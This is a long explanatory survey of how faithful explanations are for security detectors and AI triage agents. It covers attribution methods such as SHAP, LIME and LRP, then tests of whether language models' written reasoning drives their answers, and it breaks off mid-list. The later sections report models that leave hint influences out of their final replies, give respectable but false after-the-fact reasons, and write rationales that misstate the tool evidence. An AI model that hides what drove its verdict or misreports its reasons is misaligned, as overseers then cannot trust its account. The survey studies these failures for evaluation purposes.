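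The bars are still easy to misread. Failed MFA has a value of 0.30, so an analyst might expect the score to fall from 0.90 to 0.60 without it, which is still malicious. In the table, the score without it is 0.40, which reverses the verdict. The Shapley value is smaller than the real drop of 0.50 because it also averages in cases where the classifier isn't given the new country, and failed MFA adds little in those cases.

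SHAP's averaging helps when the evidence is redundant. In the invented email described earlier, which had a link to a fake login page and a malware attachment, removing either finding alone barely changed the score. The Shapley values are 0.42 for the link and 0.43 for the attachment, so a SHAP chart would correctly show that both mattered.

An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features, which means 8 scores for three features and more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any classifier, samples combinations and fits a linear model to the scores, much as LIME does. But LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to those that keep almost all of the features or almost none. With 12 features, a copy that keeps one feature counts about 250 times as much as a copy that keeps six.

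Most classifiers also can't score an alert with a missing feature. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other data and average the resulting scores, which treats the features as independent. This can create impossible records, such as a sign-in from a new country at zero distance from the user's last sign-in. The bars in the explanation then depend partly on how the classifier scores those records.

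### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six attribution methods on four neural networks they rebuilt from earlier research. Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, while DAMD detects it from the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 document features, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in C and C++ code. All four classified more than 90% of their test cases correctly.

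LIME, SHAP and LEMNA treat the network as a black box. LEMNA's designers made it for security data, and it fits a mixture of several linear models where LIME fits one. The other three methods need access to the network's internals:

- Gradients measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each feature.
- Integrated gradients adds up that response along a path from a blank input to the real one.
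- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the network's units, working backward layer by layer until it reaches the input.

The explanation methods often picked different features for the same verdict. On VulDeePecker, each method produced a different list of top ten features. Warnecke and colleagues therefore proposed six criteria for judging which explanations were better.

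The most important for faithfulness is descriptive accuracy, which is an intervention test. The tester removes the k features that the explanation ranks highest and records the remaining score for the original verdict:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to zero)

If the explanation found the features that mattered, removing them should make the score fall quickly. In the sign-in example, if an explanation ranks the new country first and failed MFA second, removing them in that order lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20 and then to 0.10. If it ranks the new device first and failed MFA second, the score falls to 0.80 and then to 0.30. Warnecke and colleagues summarized each curve by the area under it, so lower numbers are better.

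Sparsity is the degree to which an explanation gives most features almost no relevance, because an analyst can inspect only a few. Stability is how far the top features stay the same when someone runs the method again on the same case, with 1 meaning complete overlap. Efficiency is the time the method takes. The averages over the four detectors were:

| Method | Needs internals | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per case |
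|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

SHAP came last on descriptive accuracy despite its mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees hold for exact Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP only estimates. They also concern how the values add up, and do not cover how fast the classifier's score falls when someone removes the top features together.

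A chart from a black-box method is a poor record of a decision, because another run can produce a different chart. In the stability tests, the classifier and the case stayed the same, but the methods drew new random copies of the case for each run, and on average fewer than half of the top features reappeared. On DAMD, where the comparison used the top 50 features, two runs of LIME shared about two. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA only 500 copies per case, and some of the apps had more than half a million features. More copies would probably give steadier charts but take longer.

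Completeness, the fifth criterion, is whether a method can produce a usable explanation for every input. The methods that use the classifier's internals passed. The black-box methods failed on many harmless apps because they learn from altered copies of an app that get the opposite verdict. Switching off features rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, whereas a harmful app soon looks harmless once its few malicious features are off. For 69% of the harmless apps in the Drebin+ data, fewer than one copy in twenty got the opposite verdict, and SHAP returned only zeros for one such app. An analyst in a SOC checking whether the product had wrongly closed an alert would need an explanation of a harmless verdict.

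Warnecke and colleagues relied on published attacks to assess robustness, the last criterion. These attacks show that an adversary can manipulate explanations from all these kinds of method, but usually needs access to parts of the system.

"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" recommends integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both need access to the classifier's internals, which a vendor has but a customer usually doesn't. For outsiders, the paper suggests using LIME, or training a copy of the classifier on the original's outputs and explaining the copy. When LRP was applied to such copies, their top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+.

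### Sanity checks on Android malware

Fan, Wei and colleagues got much better results for LIME in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020). They used five collections of Android malware, of 1,260 to 9,133 samples each, and 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. Their detectors used 295 features and were mainly random forests, which combine the votes of about a hundred decision trees. They tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE.

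The methods gave different explanations here too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between their top features was below 0.3 on every collection. For one app, LIME counted permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against malware.

Fan and colleagues then scored each method on three measures. For stability, they trained forests that differed by about one tree and compared the explanations. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, while LEMNA averaged below 0.4. For effectiveness, they flipped the values of the top-ranked features and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME did best, and nearly every verdict changed once they had flipped enough of the features it ranked highest.

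The effectiveness result is closer to the earlier study's than it appears, because both teams found that LIME picked out decisive features better than SHAP or LEMNA did. Fan and colleagues had no figures for integrated gradients or LRP because they tested only methods that work without access to a model's internals.

The gap in stability is harder to explain. Having fewer features probably helps, but LIME was unstable on Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector, which has only 135 features. Fan and colleagues may have used more copies per case, or their forests may be easier to approximate than neural networks. A SOC therefore can't tell whether LIME is stable on its own product without running it several times on the same alerts.

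Their third measure, robustness, is high when a method gives similar explanations for malware of the same family and different explanations for other families. It has little to do with attackers. On a collection of 36 families, LIME averaged 0.611, SHAP 0.354 and LEMNA 0.144. But the measure assumes that the classifier recognizes every member of a family by the same features. If the classifier used different features for different members, a faithful method would score badly.

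Fan and colleagues also found that LIME's top features matched the malicious behaviors that human analysts had documented for several families. This match makes the explanations plausible, but the flipping test is much better evidence that they are faithful.

### When methods disagree

In security research, an SoK, or systematization of knowledge, is a paper that reviews and organizes a field. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) also ran their own experiments for *SoK* and asked an experienced practitioner to comment on each.

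For the log experiment, the researchers trained DeepLog, a neural network that reads ten events from a system log and predicts the next. It flags a sequence when the next event doesn't match its prediction. On logs from a large file-storage system, it had 95% precision and 93% recall. For one flagged sequence, three attribution methods gave the most weight to the first event, a notice that the system was receiving a block of data. Three others, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion, gave the most weight to a notice that a process was terminating.

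The expert, with over ten years of experience, agreed with the second group and thought the first event should not have featured at all. This opinion is good evidence about the logs but weak evidence about how DeepLog decides. DeepLog may have relied on the first event, and if it did, the methods the expert rejected were the faithful ones.

A second expert looked at eight explanation methods applied to a PDF malware detector and said they would use only those that ranked the average position of images as the top feature. An analyst who picks explanations this way will rarely discover that a detector works differently from how they expect.

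The results of the PDF experiment also differ from those of Warnecke and colleagues, although both experiments used integrated gradients and the Mimicus data. Counts of JavaScript elements dominated the explanations of malicious files in Warnecke and colleagues' study, but none appears among the method's top ten features in the later experiment. Each team trained its own network, so the networks may have learned to use different features, or the teams may have prepared the data differently.

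Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. In the sign-in example, failed MFA has a Shapley value of 0.30, which averages its effect over different combinations of features, while removing it from the full set lowers the score by 0.50. The two results can even have opposite signs if a feature raises the score of the app being explained but lowers it in most other combinations. An analyst usually sees a single chart and may not know which measure it shows.

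### Near-zero weights on network traffic

An analyst can also misread a chart with very few bars. Another *SoK*, by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), includes a worked example using CTU-13, a public dataset of network traffic from ordinary computers and from machines that researchers infected with real malware. Each record, or flow, summarizes one connection, including its start time, ports and size. The detector was a gradient boosting machine, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees.

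Nadeem and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain 140 of the detector's verdicts. By their measure, the two methods disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features. For one harmless flow that the detector had flagged, SHAP gave its largest value, 0.23, to the state of the connection, while LIME gave the same feature a weight of 0.01.

For almost all of the flows, LIME gave every feature a very low weight. Nadeem and colleagues say this means LIME's confidence about the verdict is low, given the flow's surroundings. They say it is a mistake to conclude that no feature matters much and that the detector would therefore give similar flows the same verdict. LIME draws the best straight line it can, and that line is nearly flat if the score hardly varies close to the flow or if it jumps up and down with no linear pattern. In the second case, a tiny change to the flow could reverse the verdict.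 The estimate of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues recommended would help an analyst tell the two cases apart.

### Detectors that had learned the wrong thing

The best results for attribution come from the same network-traffic example. The detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malicious and harmless flows) of 86.4%. A SHAP summary of its verdicts showed that the detector relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time.

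Two of these make no sense as signs of an attack. The start time is a count of seconds since 1970, so every new flow will have a value the detector has never seen. The operating system usually assigns the source port arbitrarily, but the infected machines in the collection used only a small set of port numbers. The detector had partly learned when and where the researchers made their recordings. Regularities like these, which come from how the data was collected and have nothing to do with the task, are called artefacts.

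Nadeem and colleagues confirmed the finding by changing the start time of a harmless flow. The detector had given the flow a 65% probability of being malicious. When they moved its start time back by four weeks, the detector gave it a 94% probability of being benign. When they retrained the detector without the start time and source port, its balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. They count this as an improvement because the earlier figure depended on features that would be useless on a real network. An ordinary accuracy test on the same collection would not have caught the problem, since the test data contained the same misleading patterns. Several published detectors had also used start time and source port.

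They conclude that developers should prefer models that people can read directly. A decision tree with nine nodes scored 83.6% on the same data, close to the more complex detector, and people could see without SHAP that it used start time and source port. Without those two features, the tree's score fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The tree had nearly matched the detector mainly because the artefacts made the task easy, which weakens this example as an argument for simple models.

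Other teams found artefacts in the same way:

- Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed it using words like "Posting", which came from message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.
- Warnecke and colleagues found that Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and internet access as signs of a harmless app, although malware often has all three.
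- Their PDF detector gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes on the pages. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which occurred in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. That is a sensible clue, but an attacker could avoid JavaScript or disguise it.

The explanations sometimes gave grounds for confidence too. In samples of the GoldDream malware family, integrated gradients and LRP highlighted instructions from the part of the program that intercepts text messages and calls.

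These discoveries helped developers more than they would help an analyst with one alert to close. A developer can compare many verdicts with the training data. In one attack that the network detector missed, for example, SHAP showed that port 3389 had pushed the score strongly toward benign. This looked wrong, because Windows remote desktop uses that port and attackers often target it. Only the training data explained the result, since the machines using remote desktop there were mostly harmless. An analyst with just the SHAP chart could see that the detector's reasoning was odd, but not why, or how many other verdicts it had affected.

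### From classifiers to agents

These experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and none involved an agent built on a large language model. They remain relevant to products that use a classifier, including agents that call one as a tool. Applying the same methods to a whole agent is much harder. LIME would have to rerun the agent on every altered copy of the alert, and at one minute per run, 500 copies would take more than eight hours. The agent might also choose different tools on each run, so the runs would differ in more than the features LIME switched off.

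Attribution is easier on the language model alone, as in Kuikel and colleagues' phishing experiment. Integrated gradients and LRP avoid most of the reruns but require access to the model's internals. Customers of a commercial agent can instead read the model's written account of its reasoning.

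## Tests of whether language models' written reasoning drives their answers

Many current language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and any model can write an explanation afterwards if asked. A triage card could draw on either, but only the chain of thought is written early enough to influence the verdict.

However, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily influence it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. The prompt can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, with the reasoning as a by-product. A chain of thought can contain everything needed to reach the answer without affecting it. For example, a triage agent could base its verdict directly on a sandbox report, regardless of the reasoning it writes in between.

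Researchers use three main designs to test whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it, they cut or corrupt the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or they insert a thought and ask the model what influenced its answer. The hint and corruption tests became established in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers could sway models even when their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short and added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks.

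### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, and this time the model answers D. If the hint caused the switch, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a graduate-level science test. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Five were written statements, and the sixth only moved that answer to the first position.

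The written hints coincided with a switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. For each of these, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
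| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates resemble information a triage agent receives every day. A stored lesson records how an earlier case came out, and an analyst's comment is an expert's opinion. The resemblance is loose, since Young's hints were all false and concerned exam questions. Still, lessons and comments would be a good place for a vendor to start testing its own agent.

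Rates also differed widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Rates could also vary widely by hint within a single model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the second-highest overall rate at 84.9%, but its reasoning acknowledged the earlier-conversation hint in only 16.7% of cases.

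The percentages depend on how the tester scores the reasoning. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three models to decide unclear cases, which gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B came first on one and seventh on the other.

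DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used the same six categories of hint. Young suggests that his more explicit wording of the hints explains part of the difference, along with his broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

The most relevant result for triage products may be the gap between the chain of thought and the final reply. In a rougher, keyword-only analysis, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and replies to multiple-choice questions don't usually discuss where the answer came from. A triage card is more like the reply than the chain of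 thought, so a vendor that builds its cards from the model's final output may omit influences that appear in the chain of thought.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

A hint test checks only whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A tester has to interfere with the reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer. One way is to stop the model partway through and demand an answer. If the answer is the same after a tenth of the reasoning, the model didn't need the rest. Another way is to insert an error and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that these tests measure different things. Truncation shows whether the model needs its reasoning, and an inserted error shows whether faulty reasoning constrains what follows. A model could reach the same answer without its reasoning and still follow a mistake in it.

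Results vary by model and by task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps mattered to the answer. For Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the figure was 39% for sorting news stories into four topics and 1% for mathematics. For OpenAI's o4-mini it reached 88%. The steps Grok-4 wrote rarely mattered. The paper attributes Kimi-K2.5's results to the model taking a shortcut when a single cue is enough and using its reasoning when it has to combine several. Few people would guess that a model relies more on its written reasoning to sort news than to do mathematics, so a vendor can't safely assume how its model behaves on alerts.

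*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a version of the test that would suit a visual reasoning trace. A model fills in a checklist about a case and then makes a decision. The tester edits the checklist, leaves the case unchanged and asks for the decision again. Each edit implies a specific new decision, so the tester knows what a faithful model should answer.

In triage, the checklist might record that the sender's domain is new, that the link leads to a login form and that the attachment is harmless. Suppose the verdict depends on the link, and the tester changes that entry to say the link leads to an ordinary news page. If the verdict remains "malicious", the model probably based it on the email rather than the checklist. This result would need careful interpretation, though, because the email is still in the prompt and a capable model might detect that the edited entry is false and correctly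 disregard it.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) ran the test in the other direction, removing evidence and checking whether the reasoning changed along with the answer. The model reads news articles and estimates the probability of an event, much as a triage agent reads tool results and estimates whether an alert is real. The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. To allow for chance, they compared each change in the reasoning with the variation between ordinary runs.

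Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the comparisons, how much the forecast changed was only weakly related to how much the reasoning changed (rank correlation 0.215, where 1 is a perfect match). An analyst reading such a model's reasoning would miss the influence of an important source about a quarter of the time. The model was unusual in being trained for forecasting, so the exact rate may not carry over to triage, but a vendor can run the same test by removing one tool result at a time.

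### Inserting a thought and asking about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a thought of their own at the start of a model's chain of thought, and the model continued from it as if it had written the text itself. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

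The inserted thought contained an instruction to leave the item out and a reason for doing so. Half of the reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had appropriated Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision.

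The experiment covered three open models, with 100 responses to each request in each condition, or 45,000 in all. Without an inserted thought, every model listed the expected item more than 99% of the time.

| Model | Reason inserted | Still listed the item | Disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
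| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The chain of thought can drive the answer, since inserting one sentence into it removed the expected item from most of the lists. The models' later explanations were much less reliable. The models often gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted one, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

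The results for plausible reasons are a better guide to triage than those for extreme ones, because developers train models to avoid expressing hatred, and a model may fail to repeat an extreme reason simply because of its content. The models differed widely on plausible reasons, and Qwen3-235B gave the true reason in most cases.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the model had left the item out, but they report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every response with an inserted thought. If those answers include cases where the list still had the item, DeepSeek-R1 had nothing to disclose in 43.6% of the plausible cases, and its disclosure rate in the rest could be as high as 63%.

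They also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave its false explanations and found patterns resembling those associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The strongest correlation was 0.56, but this is the maximum across many queries in one small model, so it is weak evidence about why the explanations were false.

This is a reason for a triage product to compose the card from the chain of thought. If the software instead asks the model to explain its verdict afterward, the reply may be a new explanation that sounds more respectable than the original reasoning.

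### Finding the steps that mattered

Even a genuine chain of thought may run to hundreds of steps, and a vendor that turns it into a diagram must choose which steps to show. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps affected the answer.

They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

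A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt plus the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a given answer when it continues from s. Q(s, a) is that probability after the model writes step a. When testing faithfulness, the given answer is the one the model originally gave, whether or not it was correct.

The researchers estimated these probabilities by resampling, because no one can read them directly from the model. They took the reasoning up to a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. Then they did the same with the next step included.

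In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote at step 220 that it might have set up the problem wrongly, and at step 305 that it might have misplaced point A. The two remarks look equally important on the page, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is 52%, the estimate will often fall anywhere from 40% to 65%. Du and colleagues therefore looked for shifts in the probability that lasted over the following steps. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% confident that it had moved the probability by more than ten percentage points.

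The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The models answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each. In the responses that Du and colleagues used to test readers, about 2% of the steps were consequential.

The readers were also language models. Some judged the steps without special training, and the best of these scored nine times lower than the noise ceiling, the highest score that the uncertainty in the labels allows. Others, called critics, had been trained on earlier examples of consequential steps. Du and colleagues examined the 0.5% of steps that each critic rated most important. In responses with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In responses with a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%.

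The difference may be partly an artefact. Models often went wrong when they stated the final answer, and a critic can learn to pick that step without understanding the rest. A useful triage product gets most verdicts right, so analysts would mostly be reading the kind of response on which the critics did badly. Du and colleagues did not test human readers or use security cases.

Their method also shows that a hint test can be too easy to pass. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, but with a hint about the answer, only 15% did. The hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that openly mentioned the hint did not affect it.

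A step with no advantage can still be essential. Suppose a triage agent looks up the sender's reputation in every run, and a bad result always leads to a malicious verdict. Resampling 50 times from just before the lookup gives 50 malicious verdicts, because the agent performs the lookup each time. Resampling from just after it gives the same count, so the advantage is zero, but replacing the bad result with a good one would reverse the verdict. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from logic, in which a step can be necessary and still have no advantage. Advantage shows where in a run the likely verdict changes, but a tester still has to change the evidence to find what the verdict depends on.

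The same point weakens one of their conclusions. When they turned on the model's thinking mode, the share of responses in which the right answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 continuations contained fresh reasoning, so the result shows that the model reliably reached the answer, not whether it needed the reasoning to do so.

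### Tasks that need the reasoning

Chains of thought may well be more trustworthy than these experiments suggest. A model that can't do a long calculation internally has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so it can't easily reach the answer without the text. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Most hint experiments, however, use questions that the model can answer without much reasoning, either on its own or by copying an answer from the hint.

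Du and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern. Nearly every response to problems from the AIME, a hard competition for school students, contained at least one consequential step, compared with a smaller share of responses to easy school problems.

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a task closer to triage. A small model, Qwen3-4B, decided whether requests for music playlists broke rules against hate and harm. The researchers inserted a fluent but flawed step halfway through its reasoning, then tracked how strongly the model's internal activations indicated a safety problem as it continued. In the cases they call easy, the signal shifted briefly and then returned to its earlier course, while in the hard cases the change lasted.

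Li and colleagues define a case as hard if the flawed step changed the outcome, so the reasoning mattered in the hard cases by definition. The result therefore doesn't prove that difficulty makes reasoning faithful. One of the hard cases was an easy request for classic rock tunes. The study does show that the same model, making the same kind of decision, used its reasoning in some cases and disregarded it in others, and that an observer could not have predicted which from the requests alone.

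Alert triage probably includes both kinds of case. A current model could probably recognize a crude phishing email with a counterfeit login page without writing out any reasoning. But to determine whether a sign-in from Romania followed ten failed attempts on the same account, the model has to run several queries and compare times and places, and it can't answer before it has the records.

But a model that needs the records may not need the written reasoning. Once the query results are in the prompt, it may be able to go straight from them to a verdict. The reasoning is most likely to matter when the model has to choose the next query, or count and compare entries across several results. When reasoning leads to a query, the action log also records that query, but it contains nothing similar to support the final sentence connecting the evidence to the verdict.

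Most reported emails are harmless, many of them obviously, so an average over ordinary traffic would mostly measure easy cases. A vendor should therefore test long investigations separately.

### When a security model receives false tool results

Tests on models doing security work are less common, and most concern source code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines whether a model's judgement of a program depends on things other than the program, such as whether its author is a principal engineer or a junior developer, how the task is worded, and what an earlier analysis concluded. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) describe a study with the same three kinds of cue in which all eight models were susceptible.

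Liu and Gao's own study, from October 2026, comes closest to the situation of a triage agent because the misleading information arrives as a tool's output. They asked models whether C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. The functions came in pairs, one version with a real flaw and one with that flaw repaired. Along with the code, the model received notes from an analysis program that the researchers had written.

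The researchers falsified the notes in two ways. For flawed functions, they used false assurances that the missing safety check was present. One such note cited a check at line 12, where the code only returned an error value. For repaired functions, they used false alarms that a check was missing. The model could refute either kind by reading the code. For comparison, the researchers used true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes changed.

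DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms unexpectedly raised the share of repaired functions that the model correctly cleared, from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, so a false alarm has no room to push them further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdict toward its own claim:

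asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. For deepseek-chat, the difference is about 0.11 − (−0.12), or 0.23. A positive value means that false assurances shift the verdict toward their claim more than false alarms do. Liu and Gao recorded their prediction of a positive value before testing seven more models. The average across those models was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven had a positive value.

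The written answers suggest a reason. By a keyword measure, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the line and quoting the check, but they were more likely to repeat an assurance as fact and move on. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually find the error when asked to look for it. Assurances were still somewhat harder, since the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the 57 flawed functions and every false alarm for 48 of the 57 repaired ones.

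An answer that cites a false assurance as its reason may be faithful but wrong, like the card that cited the age of the supplier's domain. The equivalent in a SOC is a card that gives "the sandbox found no malicious behavior" as the reason for closing an alert, when the malware had waited until the sandbox stopped monitoring it.

In one variation, the researchers printed the cited line of code next to each note, making the contradiction visible, but the model accepted the false assurances as before. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on flawed functions from 64% to 82%, but the gain on new functions was small and could have been due to chance.

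Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call tested every note against the code, and the main call then received the results, including a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 141 unseen flawed functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. Accuracy for qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Liu and Gao studied single functions and notes they had deliberately falsified. Real tools make different mistakes, some of them harder to refute.

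### Rationales in threat and phishing analysis

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that had to classify network traffic flows from the results of several tools. The researchers altered some of these results to favor a wrong label. In the simplest setup, models that followed the altered results cited the number of agreeing tools in 95% of their rationales. The researchers had manipulated that number, so these rationales were probably faithful.

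A more elaborate setup added a check that compares each flow with similar known ones. In 307 cases, the model adopted the corrupted label even though the check's score favored the correct one. In 88% of those cases, the rationale cited the check as support for the wrong label. One rationale described the check as favoring "benign" when it favored DDoS, an attack that floods a server with traffic. A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted the corrupted label.

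The researchers suspect that the models deferred to a combined score calculated partly from the corrupted outputs. If so, the rationales misstated the evidence and gave the wrong reason for the models' decisions. An analyst could catch the misstatement by comparing the rationale with the score in the log, but this wouldn't show that the reason was wrong.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examined phishing emails that a model had judged legitimate. The model had been instructed to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain, and the attackers had made the two match. When the model gave a readable reason, it usually cited that match. The paper describes this as faithful execution of a flawed instruction, which is reasonable, although the evidence comes from a keyword search rather than from experiments that changed the emails. An analyst would see the model's reason but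 not the instruction that gave the match so much weight.

Kuikel and colleagues' experiment on 40 emails remains the most direct attempt to measure whether models' explanations of their phishing verdicts are faithful. Other studies assume that such explanations are faithful. For example, *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) had Google's Gemini summarize models' explanations of their wrong verdicts and used the summaries to classify the causes of the errors. If the explanations were unfaithful, the classification describes the reasons the models gave rather than the actual causes.

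Some studies test whether explanations are factually correct, which is separate from whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what caused the model's verdict. In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), experts rated 90% of a sample of explanations for verdicts on web addresses as correct and sufficient. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on vulnerable code came with reasoning that was invented or wrong about how the flaw arises in the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) proposes making models write their reasoning in a fixed structure so that software can automatically check whether it is correct.

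No published study appears to have run a hint, corruption or inserted-thought test on a commercial triage product. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark introduced in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), may be the closest setting for one. An agent starts with a single alert and searches a working SIEM, the system in which a SOC collects its logs, before deciding whether to escalate. The paper uses the benchmark to compare five ways of organizing an agent's reasoning. The logs are recordings, so a tester could change one entry, such as the country of a sign-in, and run the agent again. Comparing the verdicts and rationales from both runs would show whether the stated reason changed when the decision did.

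## Experiments on how people check AI reasoning shown as text or as a graph

Rerunning an agent on altered logs can show whether its rationale is faithful. Finding out what analysts gain from reading the rationale takes experiments with people. Researchers often report that an explanation improved "understanding", but they use the word for four different outcomes:

- Self-reported comprehension is how well people say they understand, usually on a rating scale.
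- Error finding is how often people notice a mistake in the reasoning in front of them.
- Decision accuracy is how often people reach the right answer after seeing the AI's.
- Forward simulation is how well people predict what the system will decide on a new case.

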